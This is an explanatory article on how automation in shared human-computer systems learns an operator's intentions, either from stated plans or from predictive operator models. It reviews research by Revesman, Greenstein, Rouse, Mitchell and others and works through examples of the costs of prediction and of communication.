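# Stating plans or being predicted: how automation learns what its operator intends, and what each way costs

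## What are the two ways for a computer to learn what an operator intends?

Factories, cockpits and control rooms often divide their work between a person and a computer. A designer can assign each task to one or the other in advance. In a *parallel human-computer system*, the operator and the computer instead share a set of tasks, and either may take a task when it arises. This is useful because an operator who is busy with one problem may miss another, but it requires each to have some idea of what the other is about to do. Research dating back to the 1970s has concentrated on two ways for the computer to learn what the operator intends. The operator can tell the computer what he or she plans to do, or the computer can predict it from a model of how operators behave.

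In the doctoral dissertation *Validation and application of a model of human decision making* (Virginia Polytechnic Institute and State University, 1983), Revesman studied the problem using a simulated sheet metal plant. Participants watched the plant's machines for failures, and in the third experiment a computer made decisions in parallel with them.

Suppose that two machines in such a plant, a press and a cutter, fail within seconds of each other. If the operator and the computer don't know each other's plans, both may go to the press because it is more expensive to leave idle. One of them then wastes the effort while the cutter stands still. It is also possible that the operator assumes the computer will deal with the cutter, the computer's program leaves it to the operator, and nobody repairs it. Revesman was concerned about redundant action, where both do the same job. Greenstein and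 Revesman (1986), in *Development and Validation of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking*, also warned of actions that interfere with each other, which could happen if the operator slowed a machine down while the computer was speeding it up.

### Stating a plan and being predicted

In *dialogue-based communication*, the operator tells the computer what they plan to do, so the computer doesn't have to guess. In the episode above, the operator sees both failures, keys in the number of the press and then turns to it. The computer removes the press from its list and takes the cutter. But the press stays idle while the operator enters the message, and during that time the operator is not watching the other machines. If a third, more urgent failure then makes the operator change course, the message is out of date until the operator sends another.

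In *model-based communication*, the computer predicts the operator's next actions without a message from the operator. It uses an *operator model*, which represents how the operator notices events and chooses actions. Revesman's version estimates the probability that the operator has detected an event in each task, then calculates the operator's best action. In the same episode, the operator turns straight to the press. The computer has calculated that the operator has probably noticed both failures and would do best to start with the press, so it takes the cutter. The result is the same as under dialogue, but the operator spends no time on a message.

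If the operator had instead noticed only the cutter, they would have gone to it and found the computer already working on it, while the press was left unattended. Until then, neither the operator nor the computer would have had any sign that the prediction was wrong.

Revesman's dissertation calls these two methods "dialogue based" and "model based" communication, while later papers often call them "explicit" and "implicit" communication. *An Empirical Comparison of Model-Based and Explicit Communication* (Greenstein, Arnaut and Revesman, 1986) uses one term from each pair. In implicit communication, the operator need not send anything. The computer works from the model and whatever it can observe of the process, so the word "implicit" can mislead if it suggests that the operator gives a hint.

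In *Two Simulation Studies Investigating Means of Human-Computer Communication for Dynamic Task Allocation* (Greenstein and Revesman, 1986), the effectiveness of stated plans depended on how much time the operator had to spend transmitting them. The effectiveness of prediction depended on the model's *predictive validity*, meaning how often it correctly predicts what the operator does, and on the strategy the computer used to choose its own actions from those predictions. For example, if the computer predicts a 60 percent chance that the operator will take the press, it still has to decide whether to leave the press alone. If an idle press costs far more than an idle cutter, it may be safer to go to the press anyway and accept some duplicated work. *Application of a Mathematical Model of Human Decisionmaking for Human-Computer Communication* (Revesman and Greenstein, 1986) described the aim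 as choosing computer actions that complement the predicted human ones and do not conflict with them.

### Why anyone thought of predicting the operator

The argument for prediction predates the sheet metal plant. In the mid-1970s, Rouse, Chu and colleagues at the University of Illinois, working under a NASA grant, studied how a pilot might share decisions with an on-board computer. In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (1976), they treated the cockpit as a queue. Tasks arrive at random and wait for the pilot or the computer, two "very different and imperfect servers" that communicate imperfectly.

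William Rouse, who led the group, had already simulated a human and a computer that monitored and acted on the same processes. He varied how much each knew about the other's current and planned actions, and found that more of this feedback meant fewer conflicts and better overall performance. In *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, Rouse (1977) examined the level of feedback together with other variables, including the number of tasks, the difference in speed between human and computer, and the probability that either makes an error. The simulations gave a reason to want communication, but did not show how a computer would get this information from a real operator.

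Joel Greenstein, then a doctoral student in the group and later Revesman's co-author, took up that problem in the 1976 report. He argued that an operator who must consciously keep the computer informed of present and planned actions may well spend more time reporting on the work than doing it, in which case the computer is not much help. The computer therefore needs a way to infer what the operator is attending to, which requires a model of how people detect events and divide their attention among tasks.

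The argument depends on how long it takes to state a plan compared with carrying it out, a ratio Greenstein did not measure. If a message takes one second and a repair takes ten minutes, the operator loses almost no time by stating the plan. But when tasks are short and arrive quickly, the messages can use up much of the time the computer was meant to save.

Human factors researchers describe this burden as *workload*, the share of an operator's limited time and attention that tasks demand. The Illinois group planned to vary workload directly in a flight simulation designed by Rex Walden. The pilot would steer the aircraft while watching dials for subsystem failures, which would occur at one of three rates, with a higher rate meaning a higher workload. Revesman pointed out that stating plans adds another task. Counting keystrokes may also be a poor way to measure the workload it adds. Knee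 and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, distinguished observable physical workload from cognitive workload, which an observer cannot see, and noted that automation often reduces physical workload while increasing cognitive workload. An operator who states a plan must first choose one and then put it into a form the computer accepts, and an observer can't see most of that effort.

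### Who decides which tasks the computer takes

Both methods serve *dynamic task allocation*, which means deciding during operation, rather than at design time, whether the person or the computer does each task. In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) proposed using the computer as a backup that accepts responsibility when the operator's workload becomes excessive and gives it up when the workload returns to an acceptable level. They used a threshold rule to decide when to make these changes. A simple version in the queueing literature, which Chu had reviewed in 1976, switches a server on when the line grows longer than one number and off when it shrinks to a second, smaller number. Using two numbers keeps the server from switching on and off each time a single customer arrives or leaves.

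A threshold determines when the computer steps in. To stay away from the machine that the operator is about to reach, the computer also needs information about the operator's plan, from either a message or a model.

A related distinction is between *adaptive automation*, which changes the division of work on its own, and *adaptable automation*, which changes it when the operator tells it to. Knee and Schryver described an experiment by Morris, Rouse and Ward that compared the two. Participants carried out an aerial search with no aid, with an aid that they assigned to tasks themselves (adaptable), and with an aid that used models of human performance to decide when to help (adaptive). They performed better with an aid available, and best with the adaptive one, but they preferred the adaptable aid, with which they felt more in control.

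Dialogue and prediction are ways for a computer to learn what an operator intends, while adaptable and adaptive automation differ in who decides which tasks the computer does. In that experiment, adaptable automation roughly coincided with dialogue and adaptive automation with prediction, but other combinations are possible. An operator in the sheet metal plant who keys in "press" has stated a plan without giving the computer any orders. If the computer then chooses among the remaining machines itself, the system is adaptive even though it relies on dialogue. The distinction matters for interpreting the operators' preference. People who dislike an automatic aid may dislike having a computer predict their actions, or they may dislike losing the decision about who does what, and the remedies would differ.

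### Intent from the computer to the operator

Revesman's dissertation dealt with communication from the operator to the computer, but operators also need to know what the computer is going to do. In 1976, Greenstein wrote that communication from computer to human did "not appear to be a serious problem", because a simple status indicator could show which tasks the computer was handling.

By the end of the 1980s that confidence had faded. Knee and Schryver, who worked on advanced reactor controls at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported on a workshop held there in December 1988. It addressed, among other issues, the need for "bi-directional conveyance of intent" between operators and intelligent machines. At the workshop, Thomas Sheridan said the two main functions of communication at the interface were to pass the operator's intent to the machine and the machine's state to the operator.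 Knee and Schryver argued that a machine that shares control should also convey its own intent and receive information about the operator's state. They cited Bonnie Muir, who studied trust between people and machines, for the view that the need to communicate intent grows with the autonomy and authority that people give the machine.

The reason lies in the gap between what a machine is doing and what it will do next. *Situation awareness* is the usual term for an operator's grasp of a changing situation, and the most widely used account, by Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels:

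- **Perception** of what is happening. The operator sees that the press has stopped and that the computer is working on the cutter.
- **Comprehension** of what it means. The operator understands that the cutter needs no further attention and that the press does.
- **Projection** of what will happen next. The operator expects the computer to finish shortly and can judge which machine it will take after that.

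The kind of status indicator Greenstein had in mind supports perception and may help with comprehension. For projection, the operator needs to know something about the computer's planned actions or the rule it uses to choose them.

When projection fails, the result can be an *automation surprise*, which Rushby, in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, defined as an automated system behaving differently than its operator expects. The operator's expectation comes from a *mental model*, which is their understanding of how the system works. (The operator model, by contrast, is the computer's representation of the operator.) Rushby described both the system's actual behaviour and the mental model as sets of states with permitted transitions between them, then used a program to search for sequences of events in which the two diverge. Mauro, in *Detecting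 and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, attributed surprises mainly to an inadequate mental model and inadequate information about the state of the automation.

Under model-based communication, the computer's choice depends on a prediction that the operator cannot see unless the designer provides a display for it. The operator may also not know how the model makes its predictions. Under dialogue, the operator at least knows which message the computer has received and can work out part of its behaviour from that. For example, an operator who has keyed in "press" can be confident that the computer will stay away from the press. But if three other machines are down, the message does not indicate which of them the computer will choose.

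*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, reviews research on teams of soldiers and autonomous machines. It treats how people understand the machines and how the machines understand people as separate research areas, with a third for joint teamwork. According to the report, people can trust a machine too much or too little when it doesn't do what they expect. On that view, it isn't enough for a computer to predict its operator well, because the operator must also be able to anticipate the computer.

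### The question Revesman left open

In Revesman's third experiment, performance was significantly better when the computer used the operator model than when it ignored the model. This shows that prediction can be better than having no information about the operator, but not that it is better than asking, because the experiment did not include a computer that received stated plans. Revesman therefore claimed only that modelling is a reasonable alternative to explicit communication, and asked for further research on when model-based communication is preferable to dialogue.

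## How does a computer predict an operator?

To predict an operator's next action, a computer needs an estimate of what the operator has noticed and a rule for how people respond to what they notice. Revesman's operator model handles these in two stages, and the computer uses the output of the second as its prediction.

Sheridan and Ferrell (1974), quoted in Mitchell's *Cognitive Engineering Models* (1993), argued that a formula can predict people who operate vehicles or run machines because the task and other people reward them for behaving regularly. They accepted that this limits the range of operator models, since regular behaviour is not appropriate in every situation. An operator model therefore describes a trained person doing a particular job, and Mitchell argues that it also has to represent the system that the person controls.

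### Estimating what the operator has noticed

The first stage uses *discriminant analysis*, a statistical technique for telling two groups apart. Suppose a researcher has recorded several hundred machine failures, noting for each one whether the operator noticed it promptly or missed it, how much the display changed, and how long the machine had been down. Neither measurement separates the two groups cleanly, because operators sometimes miss a large change and sometimes catch a small one at once. Discriminant analysis finds a weight for each measurement so that the weighted totals of the two groups are as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group.

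The Illinois group had used the technique before Revesman. Greenstein and Rouse, in *A Model of Human Event Detection in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations*, wrote the weighted total for task *i*, which they called the discriminant function score, as

yᵢ = vᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + vᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … + vᵢₘxᵢₘ

Each x is a feature of what the operator can see, such as the size of a change on the display, and each v is the weight for that feature. To turn the score into a probability, the model uses the mean and variance of past scores in each group, together with the *prior probability*, which is how likely an event was before anyone looked at the display. If the scores in each group follow a bell-shaped normal curve, Bayes' rule gives

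P(event | y) = p·f₁(y) / [p·f₁(y) + (1 − p)·f₀(y)]

Here p is the prior probability, f₁(y) is the height of the event group's curve at score y, and f₀(y) is the height of the other group's curve. A score that is common in the event group and rare in the other group gives a probability close to one.

Greenstein explained the choice of discriminant analysis in the 1976 report by Rouse and colleagues. Signal detection theory, which describes how well a person distinguishes a signal from noise, would not by itself give a computer an explanation of how the person detects events. Estimation theory requires a mathematical model of the process on the screen, and many realistic tasks are hard to model that way. Discriminant analysis needs only a record of cases, and Greenstein hoped that a computer could use the technique to learn from an operator's decisions what that operator considers an event.

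Greenstein and Rouse tested the approach with eight participants, who watched nine simulated processes plotted as lines on a screen. In each round the plots advanced by ten measurements, and the participants keyed in the number of any process that looked abnormal. An abnormal event made the measurements gradually noisier. The signal-to-noise ratio started at 25 and fell by 5 percent with each measurement, to about 15 after ten and about 9 after twenty. Participants earned more points for catching an event early and lost a fixed number for each false alarm.

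The participants also logged what they looked for, and these logs guided the choice of four features: the size of changes between successive measurements, the number of reversals in direction, large changes that coincided with reversals, and the size of changes in only the four most recent measurements. The model gave older measurements exponentially less weight.

Because the participants had to answer yes or no for each process, the model also needed a rule for when a probability was high enough. It assumed that a person responds "event" when

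P / (1 − P) > (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

The right-hand side contains the value of a correct rejection, the penalty for a false alarm, the value of a hit and the penalty for a miss. For example, if a hit earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 5 and the other two outcomes score zero, the threshold is odds of 0.5, so a person should respond whenever the probability exceeds one third. In practice, Greenstein and Rouse adjusted the threshold to fit each participant, along with the number of past measurements the model considered and how quickly their weight declined.

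They fitted these settings to each participant's third trial, and the model's hits and false alarms closely matched those of most participants. They then applied the same settings to the second trial, in which events were either twice or half as frequent, and the match was still reasonable for most people. This was a fairly demanding check, because a model that fit only the details of the third trial would probably have failed on the second.

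The model matched the participants less closely on timing. For events that both caught, the participants took an average of 17 to 32 measurements to respond, depending on the person and trial, while the model took 13 to 21. Greenstein and Rouse attributed this difference to their method. They ran the model on recordings of trials in which each process had returned to normal as soon as the participant responded. The model could therefore respond earlier than the participant or miss the event, but it could never respond later.

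This test is of limited use to a designer of a parallel human-computer system for two reasons. First, it compared totals, and a model can match a person's number of hits while detecting different events. A computer that shares tasks with an operator has to identify which failures the operator has seen. Second, Greenstein and Rouse calculated the weights from the true state of the processes, so the score measured how abnormal a process looked. An operator who is busy at one machine may overlook an obvious failure at another. Revesman therefore defined the output of the first stage as the probability that the operator has detected the event. Estimating this probability with discriminant analysis requires data grouped into detected and undetected failures.

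### Choosing the operator's best action

The computer then has to turn the probabilities into a single predicted action. Greenstein and Rouse used queueing theory to do this in *A Model of Human Decisionmaking in Multiple Process Monitoring Situations* (1982). Revesman used *dynamic programming*, which finds the best sequence of decisions by solving small versions of a problem and reusing the answers in larger ones.

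The method saves a great deal of calculation. Ten failed machines can be repaired in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose the computer has already found the best order for repairing the press, the cutter and the drill, ending at the drill. Any longer plan that begins with those three machines and leaves the operator at the drill may as well begin in that order, so the computer can discard plans that begin with the other one. If it keeps the best order for each combination of machines repaired and last machine visited, it stores only 5,120 partial plans.

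Sheridan and Tulga published a complete algorithm for a similar problem in *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*. Their participants saw blocks moving across a screen towards a deadline. A block's height represented its importance and its width the work remaining. Participants worked on one block at a time by holding a cursor level with it, and any block that reached the deadline disappeared along with its remaining reward.

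The algorithm builds schedules one task at a time. If a schedule H′ earns a reward r(H′) and finishes at time c(H′), then adding task k produces a longer schedule H with

r(H) = r(H′) + Rₖ(c(H′))

c(H) = c(H′) + τ + tₖ

Rₖ is the reward for task k if the person turns to it at that moment, τ is the time to switch to it, and tₖ is the time to complete it. When two schedules contain the same tasks and end in the same place, the algorithm drops one if it earns no more and finishes no sooner than the other. It then selects the schedule with the highest total reward and carries out the first task. When a new block appears, it repeats the calculation.

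Only the first task in the schedule matters for prediction. The rest is a forecast of what the operator would do if nothing else happened, but other events usually intervene in a busy plant.

### A two-machine illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the stages fit together. A press and a cutter have failed, and one person can repair either in five minutes. The first stage uses two features: the size of the change on the display (weight 0.8) and the minutes since the failure (weight 0.5). Past scores average 6 for failures that operators had detected and 2 for those they had not, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Detected and undetected failures are equally common.

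| | Press | Cutter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per idle minute | 10 | 4 |
| Size of change on display | 2 | 4 |
| Minutes since failure | 2 | 6 |
| Discriminant score | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Probability that the operator has detected it | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Repairing the press first is best for the plant. The press then stands idle for another five minutes and the cutter for ten, which costs 5 × 10 + 10 × 4 = 90. Repairing the cutter first costs 5 × 4 + 10 × 10 = 120.

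However, the operator can only act on failures they have detected. One simple way to include this is to multiply each machine's cost by the probability of detection, which gives 2 per minute for the press and 3.6 for the cutter. Starting with the press now costs 5 × 2 + 10 × 3.6 = 46, while starting with the cutter costs 5 × 3.6 + 10 × 2 = 38. The computer therefore predicts that the operator will go to the cutter, so it can take the press itself. If it had assumed that the operator had detected both failures, it would have predicted the press and gone to the cutter, where it would probably have met the operator.

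Even if this operator always chooses perfectly, the best available prediction will sometimes be wrong. If the two detections are independent, there is a 72 percent chance that the operator has noticed only the cutter and goes there, as predicted. There is a 20 percent chance that the operator has noticed the press and goes to it instead, and an 8 percent chance that he or she has noticed neither and continues to monitor, so the prediction is wrong 28 percent of the time.

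The prediction also depends on how the computer combines the probabilities. If the chance that the operator has detected the press rises to 0.40, the weighted costs become 4 and 3.6, and the rule switches its prediction to the press, even though there is still a 54 percent chance that the operator has noticed only the cutter. Weighting the costs makes sense if the probabilities describe the operator's own uncertainty about whether a machine has failed, as they did in Rouse's earlier formulation. If they describe the computer's uncertainty about what the operator knows, it is safer to work out the best action for each possible case and predict the most likely action.

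### How often the predictions were right

Revesman tested the model in two experiments with the simulated plant. In the first, the model's first stage predicted over 80 percent of actions correctly. In the second, the entire model predicted nearly 85 percent. Greenstein and Revesman later reported that the two-stage model had a predictive validity of over 80 percent across a range of situations. An earlier paper on the work, *An Empirical Validation of a Model of Human Decision Making*, reported over 70 percent.

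The whole model did better than its first stage, even though the second stage depends on the first and could add errors of its own. This may be because the figures come from different experiments. The first stage can also make mistakes that don't affect the predicted action. In the illustration, an operator who has noticed the press will go there whether or not he or she has also noticed the cutter, so an error about the cutter would not change the prediction.

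An accuracy of 85 percent means that about one prediction in seven is wrong. How good that is depends on how well a much simpler rule would do. If 80 percent of operators' decisions were to keep monitoring, a computer that always predicted "keep monitoring" would be right 80 percent of the time, but it would be useless because it would be wrong every time an operator went to a machine. If operators instead chose among ten machines about equally often, guessing would be right only 10 percent of the time, and 85 percent would be impressive. A designer would therefore want to see the accuracy for each kind of action, especially those in which the operator and the computer could get in each other's way.

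The accuracy is also for predicting only one step. If each prediction had an independent 85 percent chance of being right, the computer would predict five actions in a row correctly about 44 percent of the time. It therefore helps to predict again after each action, as Sheridan and Tulga's algorithm does after each new arrival.

### When people do not choose the best action

According to Revesman's abstract, the second stage produces "the appropriate action for the human to take". This advice predicts what operators will do only to the extent that they would choose the same action without being told. Assuming that they would is convenient because the designer can calculate the best action from costs and repair times, without first studying how people choose.

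Sheridan and Tulga's experiments offer some support for using an algorithm to predict an operator's choices. In the baseline condition, their three participants earned 91, 93 and 94 percent of the total available value. But different sequences of choices can earn similar totals, so high scores don't show that the participants made the same choices as the algorithm. Sheridan and Tulga therefore used several measures of fit, including the percentage of time that the person and the algorithm worked on the same task. That measure is more relevant than total earnings for a computer that has to stay out of the operator's way.

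Researchers added a reaction time and two discounts to make the algorithm more like a person. One discount reduced the importance of tasks later in a planned sequence, and the other did the same for tasks far from their deadlines. The first was more useful. The discount rate at which the model spent the most time on the same task as the person was about the same for several participants. The discount for distant deadlines showed no such pattern.

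Some discounting also improved the model's earnings when new blocks kept arriving. Without it, the model sometimes began with an unimportant block that was about to disappear, because there was just enough time to do an important one afterwards. If another important block then appeared, there was no longer time for both important blocks. Planning less far ahead left more time for new arrivals. The best action thus depends on what the operator expects to happen, and a computer that uses different assumptions will make wrong predictions even about a perfectly rational person. In *Dynamic Decisions and Work Load in Multitask Supervisory Control*, Tulga and Sheridan (1980) later added an estimator to the optimizing algorithm.

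It is difficult to tell from people's actions how far ahead they plan. In 1976, Greenstein proposed asking participants to enter a string of actions in each round. The first would be the actual decision, and the others would show what the participant would do if the earlier ones in the string were unavailable. The length of the string would give some idea of how far ahead the participant was planning.

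In *A dynamic decision model of human task selection performance*, Pattipati, Kleinman and Ephrath (1983) also assumed that people choose near-optimally. They used a normative model, which is based on how people should choose, to predict which tasks people would select when the tasks differed in value, time required and deadline.

There is also evidence against an optimizing model, which would give task priority a central role. In *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control*, participants divided their attention between a robotic arm and an environmental control system while a head tracker recorded where they looked. Priority did not influence how they allocated their attention, and they stayed longer with the more difficult tasks. A model based on participants' ratings of four task attributes fit better, explaining over 95 percent of the variance in attention across eight conditions.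 That figure is not comparable with Revesman's 85 percent because it describes how people divided their attention overall, while Revesman's model had to predict individual actions.

People may also stop looking once they find an acceptable option. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, trace this idea, called *satisficing*, to Herbert Simon. A satisficing decision maker accepts an option when its payoff exceeds a threshold, which takes less information and calculation than finding the best one. In the sheet metal plant, a satisficing operator who knows about both failures might go to the cutter because it came to mind first and seemed worth repairing.

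If operators behave like this, the second stage will predict well when the first acceptable action is also the best one, and fail repeatedly when the two differ. It could average 85 percent accuracy and still be wrong nearly every time in one type of episode. More data for the first stage would not help, since that stage may already identify exactly what the operator has noticed. The designer would have to either train operators to follow the optimizing rule or replace it with one that describes how people choose.

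### The operator function model

A designer can also work from a description of the operator's job, which avoids assuming that the operator always chooses the best action. Christine Mitchell's *operator function model* represents the operator's activities as a network. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) arranges these activities in a hierarchy in which functions divide into subfunctions, subfunctions into tasks, and tasks into individual actions. Several activities at the same level can be under way at once. The links represent system events, or results of the operator's actions, that start or end an activity.

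Mitchell's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied the model to a simulated NASA satellite control room. The operator had to check data from up to five spacecraft at a time, replace failed equipment and respond to requests for unscheduled contacts. The schedule that assigned equipment was often as much as twelve hours old, so it sometimes listed equipment that had since failed or was already in use. When this happened, the system prompted the operator to find a substitute. In the network, that request activates a function with three tasks: identifying the equipment causing the conflict, finding a replacement and reconfiguring the connection. The computer then predicts that the operator's actions will belong to those tasks.

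The model predicts a set of plausible activities, but not which one the operator will do first. This is realistic, because there are often several acceptable ways to do the same job, but it makes the prediction less specific. If the computer in the sheet metal plant could predict only that the operator would repair either the press or the cutter, it could not determine which one to take.

Mitchell's group built the model into a program called OFMspert, which interprets the operator's actions as they occur. When an event activates a function, the program posts the function, with its subfunctions and tasks, on a shared data structure called a blackboard. When the operator acts, the program connects the action to every current task it could support. For example, if the operator requests a display that helps with both checking data and finding spare equipment, the program links the request to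 both tasks and uses later actions to resolve the ambiguity. If it cannot connect an action to any current task, it adds the action to a list of problems, which it re-examines as new information arrives. When another event ends the function, the program assesses what the operator did and removes the function from the blackboard.

Two studies compared the program's interpretations with human ones. In the first, an expert went through 30 hours of recorded sessions from ten operators and decided what each action was for. In the second, two operators explained their actions aloud while they worked, and the experimenter asked "Why?" when they forgot. Mitchell reported that the program compared favourably in both studies. It did especially well on important commands for reconfiguring equipment. Many mismatches occurred when operators were browsing or planning ahead, because the network did not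 include those activities.

These studies tested whether the program could interpret an action after the operator had taken it. This is easier than predicting the action, so the results are not directly comparable with Revesman's figures. The failures are still relevant to prediction, because a program whose network doesn't represent planning can neither predict nor explain a sensible action such as looking up equipment for a future contact.

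### Recognising a plan from actions

OFMspert is an example of *intent inference*, or *plan recognition*, in which a computer works out a person's goal or plan from observed actions and context. In the basic form of intent inference, the designer supplies a library of plans, each with a goal and the steps that achieve it. The computer looks for the plan that best explains the operator's actions and predicts that the operator will take the next step in that plan.

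A computer can use probabilities to predict what an operator will do next. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator is either starting a routine inspection, with a probability of 70 percent, or preparing to repair the cutter, with a probability of 30 percent. The operator then fetches a spare blade, which people do for 80 percent of repairs but only 10 percent of inspections. The probability of a repair rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77 percent. If the next step in a repair is to disconnect the power, the computer can now expect the operator to do that.

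Plan recognition requires some evidence from the operator, whereas Revesman's model can make a prediction from the state of the plant before the operator moves. Which is more useful depends on the length of the task. In a twenty-step repair, the first two steps may reveal the plan early enough for the computer to help with the rest. But if the operator only has to walk to a machine and press a button, the computer may not recognise the plan until the task is almost finished.

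The method is also harder to apply when operators interrupt one plan to begin another or when one action serves several purposes. OFMspert handles this by keeping every plausible connection, which reduces the risk of settling on the wrong plan too early but means the computer must wait longer before it can act with confidence. The designers of the Pilot's Associate programmes, which built computer assistants for combat aircraft, faced these problems too.

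A computer can use the same comparison to look for the operator's mistakes. NASA's *Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS)* contains a hierarchical model of the preferred way to control a system. It predicts the operator's activities from that model and the current context, then checks each action against its predictions to detect deviations that may affect safety. *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) describes a related system for tracking operators' activities.

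An unexpected action may indicate an operator error in CATS, whereas in Revesman's experiments it counted as an error by the model. In either case the computer detects only a mismatch, which is not enough to determine whether the operator has slipped, has found another acceptable method or knows something that the designer left out. A system that predicts that operators will follow the preferred procedure will be least reliable when they have good reasons to depart from it.

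### Learning to predict from records

Writing a network or a plan library by hand takes a detailed study of the job, and the result covers only the activities the designer thought to include. The computer can instead learn the pattern from records of what operators did. Discriminant analysis is a simple form of this, since the computer calculates the weights from past cases, although a person still has to choose the features.

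The idea of having a computer learn directly from its operator is almost as old as research on parallel human-computer systems. Greenstein described work in the early 1970s by Amos Freedy and colleagues, whose computer aids learned a single task by observing a person do it and took over once the aids' confidence was high enough. Greenstein suggested a similar arrangement for monitoring several processes, in which the computer would analyse the operator's decisions for a time before offering help.

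Language models extend this approach to users of ordinary software. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so it can predict a user's next action from a log of what the user has opened, typed and clicked. The designer need not list the possible plans in advance or assume that the user chooses optimally. But the model may reproduce habits in the log without representing the reasons for them, so its predictions can fail in unusual situations, when the user has most reason to act differently.

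A learned predictor's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. A model with data from a user's earlier sessions has an advantage over one without it. A test that accepts any of the model's five most likely actions is easier than one that accepts only the first. Predicting that a user will open a document is easier than predicting which one. For a computer that shares tasks with an operator, the relevant test uses new sessions, requires a single answer and describes the action precisely enough for the computer to leave it to the operator.

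Accuracy can also change once the computer begins to act on its predictions. Revesman validated the model before the computer became a parallel decision maker in the third experiment. When the computer starts repairing machines, it changes which failures remain, and operators may change their habits. If they learn that the computer usually repairs the press, they may stop repairing it themselves, even when it costs more to leave idle than the other machines. A model that learned from people working alone would then have to predict behaviour that its use had changed, and its designer would need to measure predictive validity again with the computer at work.

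## What does it cost an operator to state a plan?

Stating a plan removes most of the computer's guesswork. The computer no longer has to estimate whether the operator has noticed the press or would choose it over the cutter. But the operator has to do extra work, and the keystrokes may be the smallest part of it.

Research on conversation helps to identify the rest. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) described how people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose, which they called *grounding*. They listed eleven costs of doing so. The speaker has the costs of formulating and producing a message, the listener has those of receiving and understanding it, and both share those of delays, mistakes and repairs. They were writing about pairs of people, but an operator has many of the same costs when the other party is a computer.

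### From intention to message

The operator first has to form the plan. They might have done this anyway, but people can often put off a choice. An operator crossing the floor towards two failed machines can wait to decide which to repair until they have seen both up close. If the computer needs to know sooner, the operator has to choose with less information. Choosing early also takes attention and memory that would otherwise go to watching the plant.

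Next, the operator has to put the plan in terms that the computer accepts. Suppose the operator intends to repair the press unless the drill gets worse. If the interface accepts only machine numbers, the operator has to remember that the press is number 4 and leave out the condition, so the computer receives a simpler plan than the one the operator has in mind. Clark and Brennan noted that unfamiliar things are harder to describe than familiar ones, so this step is probably hardest when the operator is new or the fault is rare.

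Entering the message occupies the hands and usually the eyes. Clark and Brennan ranked speech as the fastest way to produce a message, then typing, then handwriting. They also counted a start-up cost, the effort of getting the other party's attention, which for an operator may mean walking to a terminal or finding the right screen. Sometimes the operator has to state the same plan twice, as when an air traffic controller gives a pilot a clearance by radio and then types it into a computer.

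The operator then has to check that the computer has the right message. People do the same with each other when details matter. Clark and Brennan reported that customers calling British directory enquiries read the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time. People also split long messages into instalments and confirm each one, because a listener can hold only so much in memory. A ten-step plan therefore takes more confirming than a single machine number. Skipping the check can be dangerous. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that communication errors accounted for 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents over two decades.

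An operator who changes plans has to send the computer another message. They have to remember what they last told it, notice that it no longer holds, and go through the earlier steps again. Clark and Brennan observed that mistakes in conversation tend to snowball, so speakers try to correct themselves as soon as they notice one. But operators often change plans because something urgent has happened, and they then have to make the correction while dealing with the emergency. If they skip the correction, the computer keeps acting on the old plan.

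### Why the cost rises when the operator is busiest

Plans go out of date faster when urgent events are frequent. Suppose a repair takes five minutes and any urgent failure during that time forces the operator to change plan. If urgent failures arrive at random, once every 20 minutes on average, the operator has a 22 percent chance of having to send a correction before finishing. If they arrive once every five minutes on average, the chance is 63 percent.

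Each message also delays all the work waiting behind it. In the simplest queueing model, which assumes random arrivals and random repair times, the average time from a failure to the end of its repair is

W = S / (1 − λS)

S is the average time the operator spends on each failure, and λ is the average number of failures per minute. Suppose a repair takes four minutes and stating the plan adds half a minute, so that S rises from 4 to 4.5. With a failure every ten minutes, W rises from 6.7 minutes to 8.2. With a failure every five minutes, it rises from 20 minutes to 45, because the busier operator has hardly any spare time to catch up. This calculation leaves out the failures that the computer repairs because of the message, which may be enough to justify the delay.

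*Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming* (Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2022) measured how people fit such messages around other work. Its 32 participants guarded the area around a building while a simulated robot searched it. They had to identify the people and vehicles that entered the area, one about every ten seconds in the easier session and about every five in the harder one. When a person appeared, the robot asked whether its assessment of that person was correct. The participant could agree, or disagree and choose one of three corrections.

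For 15 participants, the robot used what the researchers called a directive style, and the exchange ended there. For the other 17, it used a nondirective style and replied that it agreed or disagreed with the answer. Participants took between 3.6 and 4.0 seconds on average to answer a question with either style, which was most of the time between arrivals in the harder session. They may have spent some of those seconds on other work before turning to the question, so the figure may overstate the attention it took.

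The robot's extra reply made little difference when participants had time to spare. They took about four seconds to identify a dangerous person with either style. In the harder session, the time stayed at 4.0 seconds with the directive robot but rose to 6.0 with the nondirective one. Both groups answered the robot's questions equally accurately. Their overall workload ratings were similar, at 53.0 and 51.6, but eye tracking suggested a higher workload with the nondirective robot. Wright and colleagues concluded that task load affected performance more than style did, and that the problem was the amount of work people had to do in a fixed time.

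This is useful evidence about the burden of one additional message, but both groups had to communicate, so it doesn't show what participants would have gained by not communicating at all. The answers also had no effect on the simulation, so participants had the extra work of the exchange without getting any help from it. The groups were small, and for the identification task, Wright and colleagues relied on the size of the differences because their statistical tests had little power.

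People can protect their main task by answering late. Wright and colleagues described an earlier experiment in which participants steered a robot through a congested area while it asked them questions. Most answered, but some waited until they had finished what they were doing. A late answer may be harmless if the robot can wait, but a computer choosing between the press and the cutter cannot use a plan that arrives after the operator has reached the press.

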